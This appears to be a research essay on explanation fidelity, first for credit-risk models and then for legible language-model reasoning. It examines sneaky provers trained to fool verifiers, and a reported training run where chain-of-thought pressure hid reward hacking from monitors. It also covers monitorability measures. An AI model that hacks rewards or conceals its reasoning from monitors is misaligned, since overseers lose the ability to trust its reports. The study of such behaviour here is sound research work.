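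But the 0.895 measures how well the explanation predicts defaults, and a rejected applicant wants to know how the black box reached its decision. SHAP's curves miss about a fifth of the variation in the black box's predictions, while the GAM's curves describe the GAM exactly. The missing part is mostly the effect of combinations of features. Selbæk and Hammer also give these combinations as the reason the black box beats the GAM. The bank would therefore gain 0.017 in AUC, but the curves would leave out the patterns that produced the gain.

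### Rewriting explanations as prose

Simplifying the explanation now often means asking a language model to turn a table of SHAP values into a paragraph. Researchers can measure what information is lost in the process. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses a language model to extract each feature's rank, direction and value from the paragraph, compares them with the original table, and sends any errors back to the model that wrote it for correction.

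*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found that cheaper models made more of these errors. On a set of German loan records, GPT-4o mini's explanations gave the applicant's checking account status as the main factor regardless of its SHAP ranking, apparently because that would be expected in lending. On employment records, its explanations described people with outside job offers as having few. Herman worried that explanations would drift towards what users expect, and here assumptions built into the language model have a similar effect. Comparing the explanation with the existing SHAP table catches the error.

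*NEURON* (2026) presents a system that explains clinical predictions in written paragraphs. The paragraphs covered features that accounted for 94% of the total SHAP contributions. They scored 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect human needs, compared with 0.56 for the raw SHAP values. This suggests that rewriting an explanation for people can make it meet their needs much better while omitting little, although mentioning a feature is easier than describing its effect correctly.

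All three projects compare the prose with the SHAP values, not with the black box, so any error in those values goes undetected. *NEURON* reports perfect completeness for SHAP, but this only means that the contributions add up to the prediction. Selbæk and Hammer point out that invented contributions with the same total would be just as complete.

### The choices that come before the first step

Herman's first step scores explanations without human judges, but people have already chosen the type of explanation model and the features. This choice can matter a great deal, as in the XOR ensemble. If researchers prefer GAMs with a separate curve for each feature, even their most faithful explanation captures almost none of the ensemble's behavior, while a tree describes it completely. If GAMs became popular because users liked their plots, choosing a GAM would introduce the bias Herman described,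 and scoring only GAMs in the first step would not reveal it.

Some human judgement is unavoidable at this point. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) write in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that evaluation without people is most appropriate for kinds of model already validated in experiments with people. Researchers would then test once whether people can use small decision trees, instead of repeating the test for every method that produces them. This would save most of the money Herman hoped to save, but the initial test would still require human evaluation.

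The choice of features is riskier, because it can hide a feature the model uses. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment, one misleading explanation left out race and still agreed with the model on 97.3% of defendants. If a developer left race out of the feature set, the most faithful explanation using the remaining features would count as descriptive under Herman's definition. Its high score would also seem to show that nothing important was missing.

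More demanding tests of the first step can catch some of this. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), on using open language models to explain closed ones, finds that two models can make matching predictions while relying on different parts of the input. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) therefore requires a proposed explanation to keep matching the network after researchers disable the parts the explanation leaves out. A bank could run a similar test from outside by changing one input at a time, including inputs missing from the explanation, and checking whether the ensemble's output changes when the explanation implies it shouldn't. It could also fit several vehicles to the same ensemble, giving each every feature the ensemble uses, and publish all their first-step scores. An auditor could then see how much fidelity the bank lost by choosing the form its staff preferred.

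## Can a description of the user be written into the explanation's objective?

Researchers can write a description of the user into the objective, and have already included traits such as reading effort when searching for a model or an explanation. Herman's own example was the user's attachment to their existing opinion. That trait is easy to write as a formula, but including it makes an explanation less faithful wherever the opinion and the model disagree.

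Herman's second proposed remedy for the bias of human judges is to add users' traits to the loss, the quantity the fitting algorithm minimises. The explanation is then adapted to users during fitting rather than afterwards. The researcher gives each trait a weight, and so decides openly how much fidelity to give up for it.

### User conviction

Herman defines user conviction as the tendency of a person or group to trust their own judgement over the explanation. It is a number C between 0 and 1, and it enters the loss as

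C × Σᵢ (uᵢ − eᵢ)²

where uᵢ is what the user expects for case i and eᵢ is the explanation's output. Herman doesn't write out the rest of the objective. The simplest way to complete it is to add a fidelity term, with fᵢ for the black box's output:

Σᵢ (fᵢ − eᵢ)² + C × Σᵢ (uᵢ − eᵢ)²

If the explanation can take any value for each case, the best value is where the derivative with respect to e is zero. That gives −2(f − e) − 2C(u − e) = 0, so

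e = (f + Cu) / (1 + C)

Suppose the bank's ensemble gives an applicant an 80% risk of default and the loan officer expects 40%. With C at 0.5, the explanation's risk estimate is (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) / 1.5, or about 67%. With C at 0, it is 80%, which is the descriptive explanation. As C rises to 1, the estimate moves toward the officer's expectation, reaching the halfway point of 60%.

Even a partial shift can reverse the apparent decision. If the ensemble's figure is 60%, the officer's is 20% and C is 0.5, the explanation gives 47%. A bank that refuses anyone above 50% would refuse this applicant, but the explanation would make them look acceptable.

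A short tree can't give every applicant a separate value, but the objective still equals (1 + C) × Σᵢ (eᵢ − tᵢ)² plus a constant, where tᵢ is the blended value from the formula above. Fitting an explanation with user conviction is therefore the same as distilling from a teacher that mixes the ensemble's outputs with the user's opinions.

When the explanation's form is restricted, fidelity can also drop suddenly. Of the two eight-leaf trees from earlier, the one that splits on missed payments disagrees with the ensemble on 5% of applicants, and the one that splits on job changes disagrees on 10%. If the officers' own yes-or-no predictions differ from the first tree's on 30% of applicants and from the second's on 20%, the objective is 5 + 30C for the first tree and 10 + 20C for the second. The first tree has the lower value when C is below 0.5 and the second when C is above 0.5, so a tiny increase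 in C can reduce fidelity by five percentage points.

The formula also moves the explanation furthest towards the views of the most confident users, whether or not their confidence is justified. This does harm even when the officer is right. If the applicant is a good risk and the ensemble has made a mistake, moving the explanation towards the officer's view hides the mistake from the person best placed to catch it.

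Herman's proposal gives the bank control, because the bank can record the value of C it used and set C to zero for an auditor. It could also calculate the conviction term without minimising it. If officers preferred one explanation method in a user study, the bank could then check whether that method's outputs were closer to what the officers already believed. This would expose the bias Herman worried about without reducing fidelity.

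### What Herman expected to go wrong

One of the three drawbacks Herman lists is that the loss may omit traits that affect people's trust or understanding. Any omitted trait will continue to bias the results, and the relevant traits may differ between applications. For example, a bank that penalised only disagreement would still favour the explanations with the most attractive layout.

Finding out what users know also takes time, because the conviction term requires the user's expectation for every case. An officer who spent one minute on each of 5,000 past loans would need 83 hours. The bank could ask about 200 loans and fit a model to the answers, but it would then be adapting its explanation to an imperfect estimate of the officer's expectations. In *See What I Mean?*, a 2025 conceptual model of how people understand explanations, domain knowledge lets a person connect an explanation to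 the underlying model, so leaving that knowledge out isn't an attractive way to save time.

The last drawback is that a loss with several goals is hard to optimise when it includes traits that the researcher has to count, such as leaves, or measure by experiment, such as reading time. The conviction term alone doesn't cause this difficulty, because it only changes the teacher's answers.

### Counting what a reader has to take in

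The closest thing to Herman's proposal for a single trait is a method for reducing cognitive load, the mental effort a task takes. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, started from GAMs. Psychologists had found that people take longer to understand a line graph when it changes direction more often. Abdul and colleagues therefore split each curve at its peaks and troughs and counted the sections, which they call visual chunks. A curve for age that falls and then levels off is one chunk, and one that falls, rises and falls again is three. Their measure is

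load = V + αL + βB

where V is the number of chunks in all the curves, L is the number of straight-line graphs and B is the number of features shown as a single bar.

The method makes a GAM easier to read by smoothing curves, replacing some with bars, and dropping features. It first drops the features that carry the least information about the outcome, and it straightens those whose relationship with the outcome is already closest to a line. This produces many models with different cognitive loads, and the developer picks one. Abdul and colleagues fitted the models to real outcomes, so the tradeoff is between cognitive load and predictive accuracy, but the same search would work for models fitted to a black box's outputs.

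They tried it on four data sets. On two of them, some of the mixed models were as accurate as the full GAM and had as little load as a short linear model. On another, accuracy rose only when load did.

To set α and β, Abdul and colleagues timed 305 people studying 27 versions of an explanation of house prices. The results support counting graphs better than they support counting bends. In the fitted equation, each extra curved graph went with a longer reading time, but extra chunks went with a shorter one when the number of graphs was held fixed. The number of chunks per graph hardly varied in the study, so they merged the two effects into one positive weight per chunk. The weight for a bar, β, also seems to be wrong. The reported value of 0.686 matches a bar's effect relative to a straight-line graph, but the formula requires its effect relative to a chunk, which is about 1.2 by their coefficients.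 With the published value, explanations made of bars look easier than the timings suggest.

In the main experiment, 398 people studied a short linear model, a full GAM or a mixed model chosen because it did well on both measures. People read the mixed model as quickly as the linear one. They read it faster than the GAM and redrew it from memory more accurately. But when they could look at the explanation again and had to say how a change in one feature would change the price, the GAM's readers did best, followed by the mixed model's and then the linear model's. Some participants struggled with the multiplication that a bar requires.

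That last result is an example of incomplete coverage, because load accounted for reading time and recall but did not account for the arithmetic people had to do to use the explanation. The bank might reasonably prefer the mixed model for an officer who has to remember it, and the full GAM for an applicant who wants to know what a higher income would change.

The measure also applies to fairly skilled readers, since only about a fifth of the people who tried to join the main experiment passed the chart-reading test.

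### Measuring readers instead of guessing

A researcher who doesn't know which trait matters could measure how people perform and put the result straight into the search. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, did this with response times. They looked for the model M that maximises

p(X | M) × p(M)

The first factor is high when M fits the data X well. The second, called a prior, usually favors models with a certain mathematical form, such as few features. Lage and colleagues instead showed participants a model and a case, asked what the model would predict, and gave a higher prior to models for which participants answered more quickly.

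Each value of the prior requires a user study, so they left people out until they had a shortlist. They first trained 500 decision trees per data set and kept only those above an accuracy threshold. Then they chose trees to test one at a time, using a statistical model that estimates the response time for an untested tree from the times for similar ones. It selects the tree with the lowest value of

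estimated time − uncertainty

If one tree is estimated at 20 ± 2 seconds and another at 22 ± 6 seconds, the second is the better one to test because it could turn out to be much faster.

This is a search of the Rashomon set for the model people find easiest to follow. Its advantage over a weighted sum is that accuracy can't fall below the threshold, however people react. On census records, for example, the threshold was 80% and the best tree reached 83%, so the search could lose at most about three percentage points of accuracy.

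In tests with machine learning researchers, response times fell over ten rounds on both data sets. The improvement was larger than the roughly two seconds that one person gained by repeating the same quiz ten times. Without a preset preference for any of these properties, the search arrived at the tree with the fewest nodes and shortest paths for the mushroom data, and the tree with the fewest features for the census records. A researcher who had fixed one of these counts in advance would have been right for one data set and possibly wrong for the other.

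Lage and colleagues found similar results in simulations that treated one count as the truth and optimised another. The best tree by one count sometimes ranked far down by the other. Measuring the true count on only a few cases often gave better results than measuring the other one precisely. This is encouraging for Herman's proposal because it suggests that a small, noisy study of real users can be more useful than an exact formula.

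But the score measures only speed, so a tree doesn't score better for helping people answer correctly. Paid online workers also varied too much for the method to be affordable. Lage and colleagues recommend testing the people who will use the model, which a bank could do more easily with its own officers than with its applicants.

### Features that people understand

A short explanation is little use if the reader doesn't know what its features mean. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, give the example of a refusal letter that cites an applicant's low "character" as the reason. They had people rate each feature on a questionnaire, the Feature Understandability Scale, and averaged the ratings to get a difficulty score from 1 (easy to understand) to 5 (hard).

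The researchers applied their approach to records of phone customers who might leave and to medical measurements that predict smoking. They used an ordinary selection method to pick the ten most useful features, then kept the five with the lowest costs. For comparison, they trained other models on the five most useful features.

| Data and model | Accuracy, five most useful | Accuracy, understandable five | Mean cost, five most useful | Mean cost, understandable five |
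|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, decision tree | 74.6% | 73.1% | 2.15 | 1.84 |
| Customers, random forest | 75.1% | 75.3% | 2.06 | 1.76 |
| Smoking, decision tree | 76.1% | 75.6% | 2.56 | 2.20 |
| Smoking, random forest | 75.7% | 75.5% | 2.56 | 2.20 |

Balanced accuracy, which counts each outcome equally however common it is, fell by at most 1.5 points, measured on a single split of each data set. The gains in understanding are less certain. Only 54 of the 163 responses were usable, or about 14 ratings per feature, and the ratings varied a lot. "Partner" was the worst-rated feature in the phone-customer data, perhaps because respondents didn't know how the records coded it. The selected features also overlap. The customer tree's five include both "month-to-month contract" and "two-year contract", which are two answers to the same question. Rossberg and colleagues have not yet tested whether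 people understand the resulting explanations better.

Their method is safer than it might look because it changes which features the model itself uses. A model trained without "character" doesn't use that column, so an explanation that leaves it out is true. Applying the same filter only to an explanation of the existing ensemble would hide the ensemble's use of "character" from the applicant.

### Letting the user choose from the frontier

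With Herman's weights, one person decides how much fidelity a trait is worth. The weights can also rule out good options. Suppose three trees have 2, 5 and 8 leaves and disagree with the ensemble on 20%, 16% and 5% of applicants. All three are on the Pareto frontier. But if the bank minimises disagreement plus a fixed penalty per leaf, it will never choose the middle tree, whatever the penalty. The middle tree beats the smallest only when the penalty is below 1.3 percentage points per leaf, and beats the largest only when it is above 3.7.

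Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, compute a set of possible explanations instead. Their program, ALPO, grows trees by a guided random search and keeps a tree unless another one it has found beats it on both fidelity and explainability. A logic solver then looks for a slightly better tree near each one it kept. If the solver proves that none exists, the tree is locally optimal, though a much better tree could still exist further away.

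An older program, Synplicate, guarantees the true frontier but is slow. ALPO's random search alone found 8 of the 12 best trees on the two main benchmarks where Synplicate finished within 20 minutes. On two others, Synplicate produced nothing, while ALPO found at least four trees for each and proved two of them locally optimal. These trees had at most five questions, so exact search is difficult even for short explanations, as Herman expected.

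The user also influences the explainability score, by giving each feature a weight for how desirable it is in an explanation. For a tree with m questions out of a maximum of B, the score is

(B − m)(W + 1) + sum of the weights of the features used

where W is the largest weight. Joshi and colleagues want smaller trees to come first and the weights to decide between trees of equal size, but the formula doesn't ensure this. Say the limit is five questions, and the officers give a weight of 4 to job changes and to years in a job, and 1 to missed payments. A tree that asks only about missed payments scores 4 × 5 + 1 = 21. A tree that asks about job changes and years in a job scores 3 × 5 + 8 = 23, so it counts as more explainable although it is twice as long.

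Weights like these could express which features people understand, or which ones they want the model to use. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment, a bonus for wanted features was one of the two changes that produced misleading explanations. ALPO does show each tree's fidelity next to its score, but the bail explanations were misleading despite their high fidelity. We can learn little from the published tests about how people would set the weights, since three of the four main benchmarks give every feature the same weight.

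### Simulated readers

If a program could imitate a reader well enough, a bank could test thousands of explanations on it without running a user study for each. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) tried this with a very crude simulated reader, a decision tree two levels deep that receives rounded numbers. To represent someone short of time, they limited it to adding up the two largest feature weights in an explanation.

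The simulated readers used explanations that were as faithful as possible. Some explanations also had to mention few features or stay the same for similar cases. The best type depended on the task. Explanations without extra requirements worked best for spotting whether a model had used a forbidden feature, because shorter ones could omit a feature with a small weight. Stable explanations worked best for judging how a change to a case would affect the output. Readers short of time predicted the model's output best from explanations with few features.

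Nofshin and colleagues then tested 156 people on the same tasks, framed as treating aliens. Of 17 differences the simulation had predicted, 7 held across all participants and 13 held among the better-scoring half. None was significantly reversed. The second result overstates the simulation's accuracy, because they chose that half using the same scores they were trying to predict, which removes much of the noise. Each group had only around ten people, so the study may also have missed some real differences. The simulation therefore looks more useful for deciding what to test on people than for replacing them.

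More recent simulations try to reproduce how people reason. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted a model's outputs from feature scores. Some students added up the scores for and against each answer. Others learned patterns in the scores alone and ignored the features' values, which is unreliable because a feature's importance depends on its value. The researchers turned each strategy into a program that remembers past examples and gives each one a weight of

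exp(−αd − λ ln Δt)

where d is how different the example is from the current case, Δt is the time since the reader saw it, and α and λ set how fast its influence falls with difference and with age. With λ at 0.5, an example four times as old counts half as much. These programs matched people's answers better than ordinary machine learning models did.

The same team compared rules with weights in *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026). Their simulated reader picks the strategy that best balances accuracy and speed. They tested it against 340 people who made 27,600 predictions and other judgements. Participants did better with weights on data about wine, where the effects were close to linear, and with rules on data about mushrooms, where they weren't. Participants also found rules harder to remember than to read. The simulation reproduced most of these results, which suggests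 that the reader and the data together determine which form of explanation is easiest to use.

All three projects were designed to keep people's prior beliefs out of the experiments. Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose topics that participants knew little about for their two projects, and in the one comparing rules and weights they also replaced "poisonous" with a neutral label. Nofshin and colleagues used aliens for the same reason. This makes sense for studying memory and attention, but it means that the simulated readers have no u, so they can't be used to predict how a loan officer with 20 years of firm opinions would respond.

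### Teaching and flattery

The formulas help with Herman's question about when it is wrong to adjust an explanation to persuade its user, because penalizing reading effort and penalizing disagreement can produce different explanations. If two officers have equal skill and time, but one believes that job changes predict default and the other believes the opposite, a penalty on effort gives them the same explanation, while a penalty on disagreement gives them different accounts of the same ensemble, each closer to its reader's opinion.

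A reasonable argument for the second penalty is that people may dismiss an explanation that is too far from what they believe, so a compromise could teach them more than the truth. Suppose an officer expects a 40% risk and accepts a share 1 − 2d of a correction of size d, so the share shrinks as the correction grows. If the officer is told the ensemble's true figure of 80%, their estimate rises by 0.4 × 0.2, to 48%. If they are told 65%, which corresponds to a C of 0.6, it rises by 0.25 × 0.5, to 52.5%, which is closer to the ensemble's output.

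The bank could test this defence by asking officers to predict the ensemble's outputs after reading one of the two explanations. If the compromise improves their predictions more than the faithful explanation does, it has taught them something, although it has also left them with a false figure that the bank would have to correct later. If it raises only their approval, it is flattery. Herman's term can't distinguish the two cases, because it measures only how close the explanation is to what the user believed before reading it.

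Penalising effort can also do harm. In the simulations by Nofshin and colleagues, shorter explanations hid forbidden features, so an officer checking for illegal discrimination needs the longer version. A measure of understanding can also bring the user's beliefs back into the objective. One of the two parts of the questionnaire by Rossberg and colleagues concerns the relation between a feature and the outcome, and someone wrongly convinced that job changes cause default might give that feature an excellent rating.

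Knowing what users believe can still help the bank teach them. It could give more weight to the applicants about whom the officer is most mistaken, by minimising

Σᵢ (fᵢ − uᵢ)² (fᵢ − eᵢ)²

If the ensemble gives two applicants 80%, and the officer expects 40% for one and 70% for the other, the first would count 16 times as much as the second. A short tree fitted this way would use its few leaves where the officer misunderstands the ensemble. It would still be persuasive in Herman's sense, but its errors would tend to occur where the officer already knows roughly what the ensemble will do.

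## Does separating the solver from the explainer work for language models?

Separating the solver from the explainer has worked in a small test on school mathematics, but only in the sense that rewriting the solver's solutions left its answers almost unchanged. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained one language model to get answers right and another to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker model could check them. They didn't test whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check.

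They aimed to avoid the legibility tax, which is the accuracy a language model loses when developers train it to write legible solutions. A solution is legible here if a person or a weaker model can easily check it.

### Checking an answer and explaining it

A model's output can be legible without being faithful, or the reverse. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* that a faithful explanation should describe how a model reasoned, even if it reasoned badly. A legible solution lets a reader verify the answer, however the model found it.

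Suppose the bank asks a language model whether the monthly payments on a loan would exceed a third of the applicant's income. A clear calculation lets a loan officer check the answer, even if the model reached it another way. But if the bank asks why the model rated one applicant as riskier than another, a clear argument is useful only if it reflects how the model produced the rating. The officer also has nothing to check the argument against, because no calculation can prove that someone will default.

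Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, used several methods for each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible.

Paid contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each of the model's solutions was correct. They were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in the model's training. The decline was steepest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where a check would be most useful.

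### The prover-verifier game

To keep solutions checkable, Kirchner and colleagues adapted a game that Anil and co-authors had proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions. A much smaller model, the verifier, reads a problem and a solution and scores how likely the answer is to be right. The game aims for two properties:

- Completeness: on every problem, the prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it.
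- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those from a prover that is trying to fool it.

A verifier that accepted every solution would never reject a correct one, but it would have no soundness, so its approval would not be evidence that a solution is correct.

Training alternates between the two models. The prover plays a helpful or a sneaky role, depending on its instructions. The helpful role is rewarded most for correct solutions that the verifier rates as convincing, and the sneaky role for incorrect ones that it rates as convincing. A new verifier then trains on solutions from all the rounds so far, half of them correct. The incorrect solutions that one verifier rated as convincing therefore become training examples for the next.

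In the main experiments, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. Over the rounds, the sneaky role needed more and more training to produce convincing mistakes, and the helpful role became more accurate. Contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, these solutions were as legible as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written derivations, and they were correct much more often.

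This is good evidence that legibility to a small model can carry over to people, because nobody used the contractors' judgements in training. The contractors also got worse at judging the sneaky solutions, as expected if people and the verifier miss similar mistakes. This second result is weaker evidence because it comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws.

The game worked similarly for verifiers with between 0.1% and 1.6% of the prover's compute. With 0.01%, training was unstable, and the prover was weak and its solutions hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover was accurate but its solutions were also hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier can't check the solutions at all, while a verifier too similar to the prover makes mistakes that the prover can easily predict. They can't rule out that better training settings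 would have helped in both cases.

### The size of the tax

The helpful prover was right about 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for the model trained only on correctness. It therefore made about twice as many mistakes, a considerable loss of accuracy in exchange for solutions that people can check.

Kirchner and colleagues thought their method might overstate how much accuracy is lost in making a model's output legible. The prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to convince the verifier, and text that is good for one purpose may be bad for the other. They suggested training one model for accuracy and a second to turn its working into a legible justification, which might lose little or no accuracy.

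The comparison also covers only two points on what may be a longer frontier. The model trained on correctness was more legible early in training, so stopping sooner would have given another combination of accuracy and legibility. Kirchner and colleagues didn't do this because they knew of no principled way to decide when to stop.

### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee divided the work much as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. They first trained a solver, rewarding it with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They then kept the solver unchanged and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions.

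Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues required the prover to be right about every problem, which mixes ability with checkability. The new definition requires only that the verifier accept the translator's solution whenever its answer is correct. A system that often makes mistakes can still be fully checkable, as long as the verifier rejects the mistakes.

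The translator has two roles, and in both it receives the problem and the solver's solution. In the faithful role, it must end with the solver's answer, right or wrong, and make the solution as convincing as it can. In the sneaky role, it is also given the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier receives solutions from both roles and gets a higher reward the better it separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

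The translator writes four versions of each solution. The training program takes the difference between the verifier's score for each version and the average of the four scores, then divides it by the scores' standard deviation. The result, v, determines the reward.

| Role and final answer | Reward if v is above zero | Reward otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful, matches a correct solver | v | −2 |
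| Faithful, matches an incorrect solver | −v | −2 |
| Sneaky, incorrect answer | v | −2 |
| Either role, any other answer | −2 | −2 |

The second row discourages the faithful translator from making the solver's mistakes look as convincing as possible. But with only four versions, v can't reach 2, so an unconvincing version of a wrong solution always loses more than a convincing one. The reward is highest for a version barely more convincing than average, so the translator has little reason to make the solver's mistakes easy to spot.

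### What the theorem shows

Kim and Lee study an idealised game in which the verifier commits to a scoring rule and the translator then responds as well as it can. They prove that any equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing, has three properties: the faithful translator always gives the solver's answer, the verifier accepts its correct solutions, and no incorrect solution can get a positive score. Conversely, for any translator and verifier with these properties, there is a sneaky translator that forms an equilibrium with them.

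The proof relies on each player's incentives. If the faithful translator changed an answer, it could earn more by changing it back. If an incorrect solution could earn a positive score, the sneaky translator would find and use it, and the verifier would lose by giving it that score.

This assumes that the translator can find any solution that would help it, and that a perfect verifier is available. A perfect verifier could work out every answer itself and ignore the reasoning, so a translator that wrote only the final answer would satisfy all three conditions. The theorem shows that the rewards favour right answers and reliable acceptance of them, but it does not show whether anyone could follow the text.

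Any gain in readability has to come from the verifier's weakness, since a verifier that can't solve a problem on its own has to rely on the written steps. This fits the poor legibility that Kirchner and colleagues found when the verifier was as large as the prover. Kim and Lee's verifier has 1.5 billion weights and their translator has 7 billion, so the two are much closer in size than the pairs that worked best at OpenAI. When they tried a smaller verifier, with half a billion weights, they saw only limited improvement in legibility.

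### Accuracy before and after translation

Kim and Lee used Llama 2, an open model from 2023, for the solver and translator. They trained on 16,000 school maths problems and tested on 1,024 others. For comparison, they trained a coupled prover with a version of OpenAI's method.

| Model | Accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
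| Solver's solutions after translation | 56.9% |
| Coupled prover | 22.3% |

The translator gave the same final answer as the solver on 99.8% of test problems, so they disagreed on about two. Their accuracy differed by one problem.

The high agreement almost guarantees the high accuracy, just as a tree with 98% fidelity must have nearly the same accuracy as the ensemble it copies. Agreement was also easy to achieve, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so the translator only has to copy a number. Separation can therefore preserve accuracy, but whether it produces solutions that are easier to check is a harder question.

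### Agreement on the answer, not the reasoning

One of Kim and Lee's own examples raises doubts about this. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. The solver's solution multiplies 42 by 3 to get 126, then adds 42 to get 168. Before training, the translator's version is wordy but includes the addition. After eight rounds, its version states that the library lent 42 books yesterday, calculates 126 for today and gives the answer as 168, but omits the addition.

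Kim and Lee say this version is much shorter and gets straight to the point. It is shorter, but the reader now has to supply the last step. The sneaky translator's final version has the same two steps and gives the answer as 126. Someone who checked only the written steps would find no error in either version, and the incorrect one looks more complete because its answer is the last number calculated. A reader can tell which is right only by going back to the question and working out what it asks for.

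A single example can't show how often the translator drops a step. But neither the reward nor the agreement score would detect a dropped step, because both depend only on the final answer and the verifier's assessment. Kim and Lee report that translations generally became shorter and more structured, and acknowledge that they ran no human experiments. Repeating OpenAI's 45-second test on the solver's solutions and the translations would show whether people judge the translations more accurately.

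### The coupled prover's large loss

The comparison with the coupled prover probably overstates the benefit of separation. The coupled prover was 35 points less accurate than the solver, while in OpenAI's experiment accuracy fell about 20 points from a much higher starting level. Kim and Lee used different models, prompts and training algorithms from OpenAI's, and gave the sneaky prover the correct answer to speed up training. They also ran their own game for eight rounds but stopped the coupled one after four, because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores.

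Kim and Lee name another possible cause. Their coupled prover could not reason before it began writing its proof, while in the separated system the solver finishes its working before the translator starts. A coupled prover that could reason privately first might lose much less accuracy, in which case some of the benefit would come from the extra reasoning and not from using separate models. They list this experiment as future work.

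The results also come from one kind of problem and from models far weaker than current ones. On harder problems, a correct solution may have no short version that a small verifier can check. The translator may also need to understand the solver's argument to rewrite it, though not to copy the answer.

### How this compares with Herman's two steps

Herman's earlier proposal, which Kim and Lee don't cite, also puts accuracy first and adaptation to the reader second. Both designs let researchers measure how much is lost in the second step. In Kim and Lee's design, that step lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

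But Herman's second step can lose fidelity to the black box's behaviour over many cases, while Kim and Lee's translator has to preserve only one answer at a time. The translator could replace the solver's argument with a completely different one and still score 100%. This does no harm in arithmetic, where a valid calculation proves the answer regardless of its source, but a translator explaining a refused loan could give the applicant a reason that had nothing to do with the refusal.

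The readers also differ, since Herman had people in mind and Kim and Lee adapt solutions to a small language model. OpenAI's tests with contractors suggest that a small model can be a reasonable substitute for human readers on school maths, but Kim and Lee's translations haven't been tested with people.

### Training pressure on the reasoning

Separation may also help because developers don't have to train the solver's written reasoning to be legible. Kirchner and colleagues warned that such training could reduce a model's accuracy and encourage it to hide its intentions. In Kim and Lee's design, the solver's reward depends only on its answer, and only the translation has to convince a verifier.

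Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run, not part of any production model, that acted directly on a model's reasoning. Google analysed the run to estimate the effect of such training. Google looked for reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to score well without doing the task as intended.

Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

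These figures measure different things, and the 61% overstates how much open hacking declined. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 26% more at the end, in line with the features of its solutions. It would have mentioned 888 at the start and 801 at the end, a fall of about 10%. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen roughly fourfold, from 112 to 459. Someone who judged the model by the words in its reasoning would have thought it was improving while its behaviour got worse.

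Google also reports a similar run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the fall in mentions, although two runs are a small sample. The comparison doesn't establish that the pressure also caused the increase in hacking, which could have happened for other reasons as training went on.

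As in the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues with the forbidden maths solutions, the text became more acceptable to the judge and less informative about the model.

### How legible is reasoning that nobody has translated?

If developers leave a solver's working alone, its value to an auditor depends on how readable it is. When OpenAI trained its model only for correctness, the model's working became unintelligible, but later measurements suggest that this isn't inevitable.

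Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, scored the reasoning of five models for legibility and coverage, each from 0 to 4, and converted the scores to percentages. Legibility is whether the user could follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the final answer. The researchers used difficult benchmarks because a model that can solve a problem without writing anything down might add its reasoning afterwards.

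| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the scoring. Emmons and colleagues tested its scores by damaging good reasoning. Scrambling the text lowered the legibility score, and removing steps lowered the coverage score. A second grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave similar results, although it scored Qwen3's legibility almost four points lower. But both graders are capable models with no time limit, so they may be able to follow text that a person could not follow in 45 seconds.

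The scores also cover only problems that the models solved correctly, because Emmons and colleagues wanted to avoid measuring confusion on problems that were too hard. This leaves out the cases where OpenAI's contractors had the most trouble, so the scores probably overstate how legible the reasoning is across everything a model attempts. Coverage also doesn't establish fidelity, since a text can contain enough reasoning to reach an answer without describing how the model reached it.

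### Do legibility and capability rise together?

Those five models can't settle the question, because nearly all their scores are close to the maximum. Following models through training is more informative. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) followed two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion weights, as they were trained on mathematics, code, science, following instructions, or mixtures of these. The rewards covered only the accuracy and format of the answers.

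They measured monitorability, or how well a reader of the reasoning can tell what influenced an answer. For most tests, they added a hint to a question and had another language model judge from the reasoning whether the hint had affected the answer. The score is

share of real influences detected × share of other cases correctly cleared

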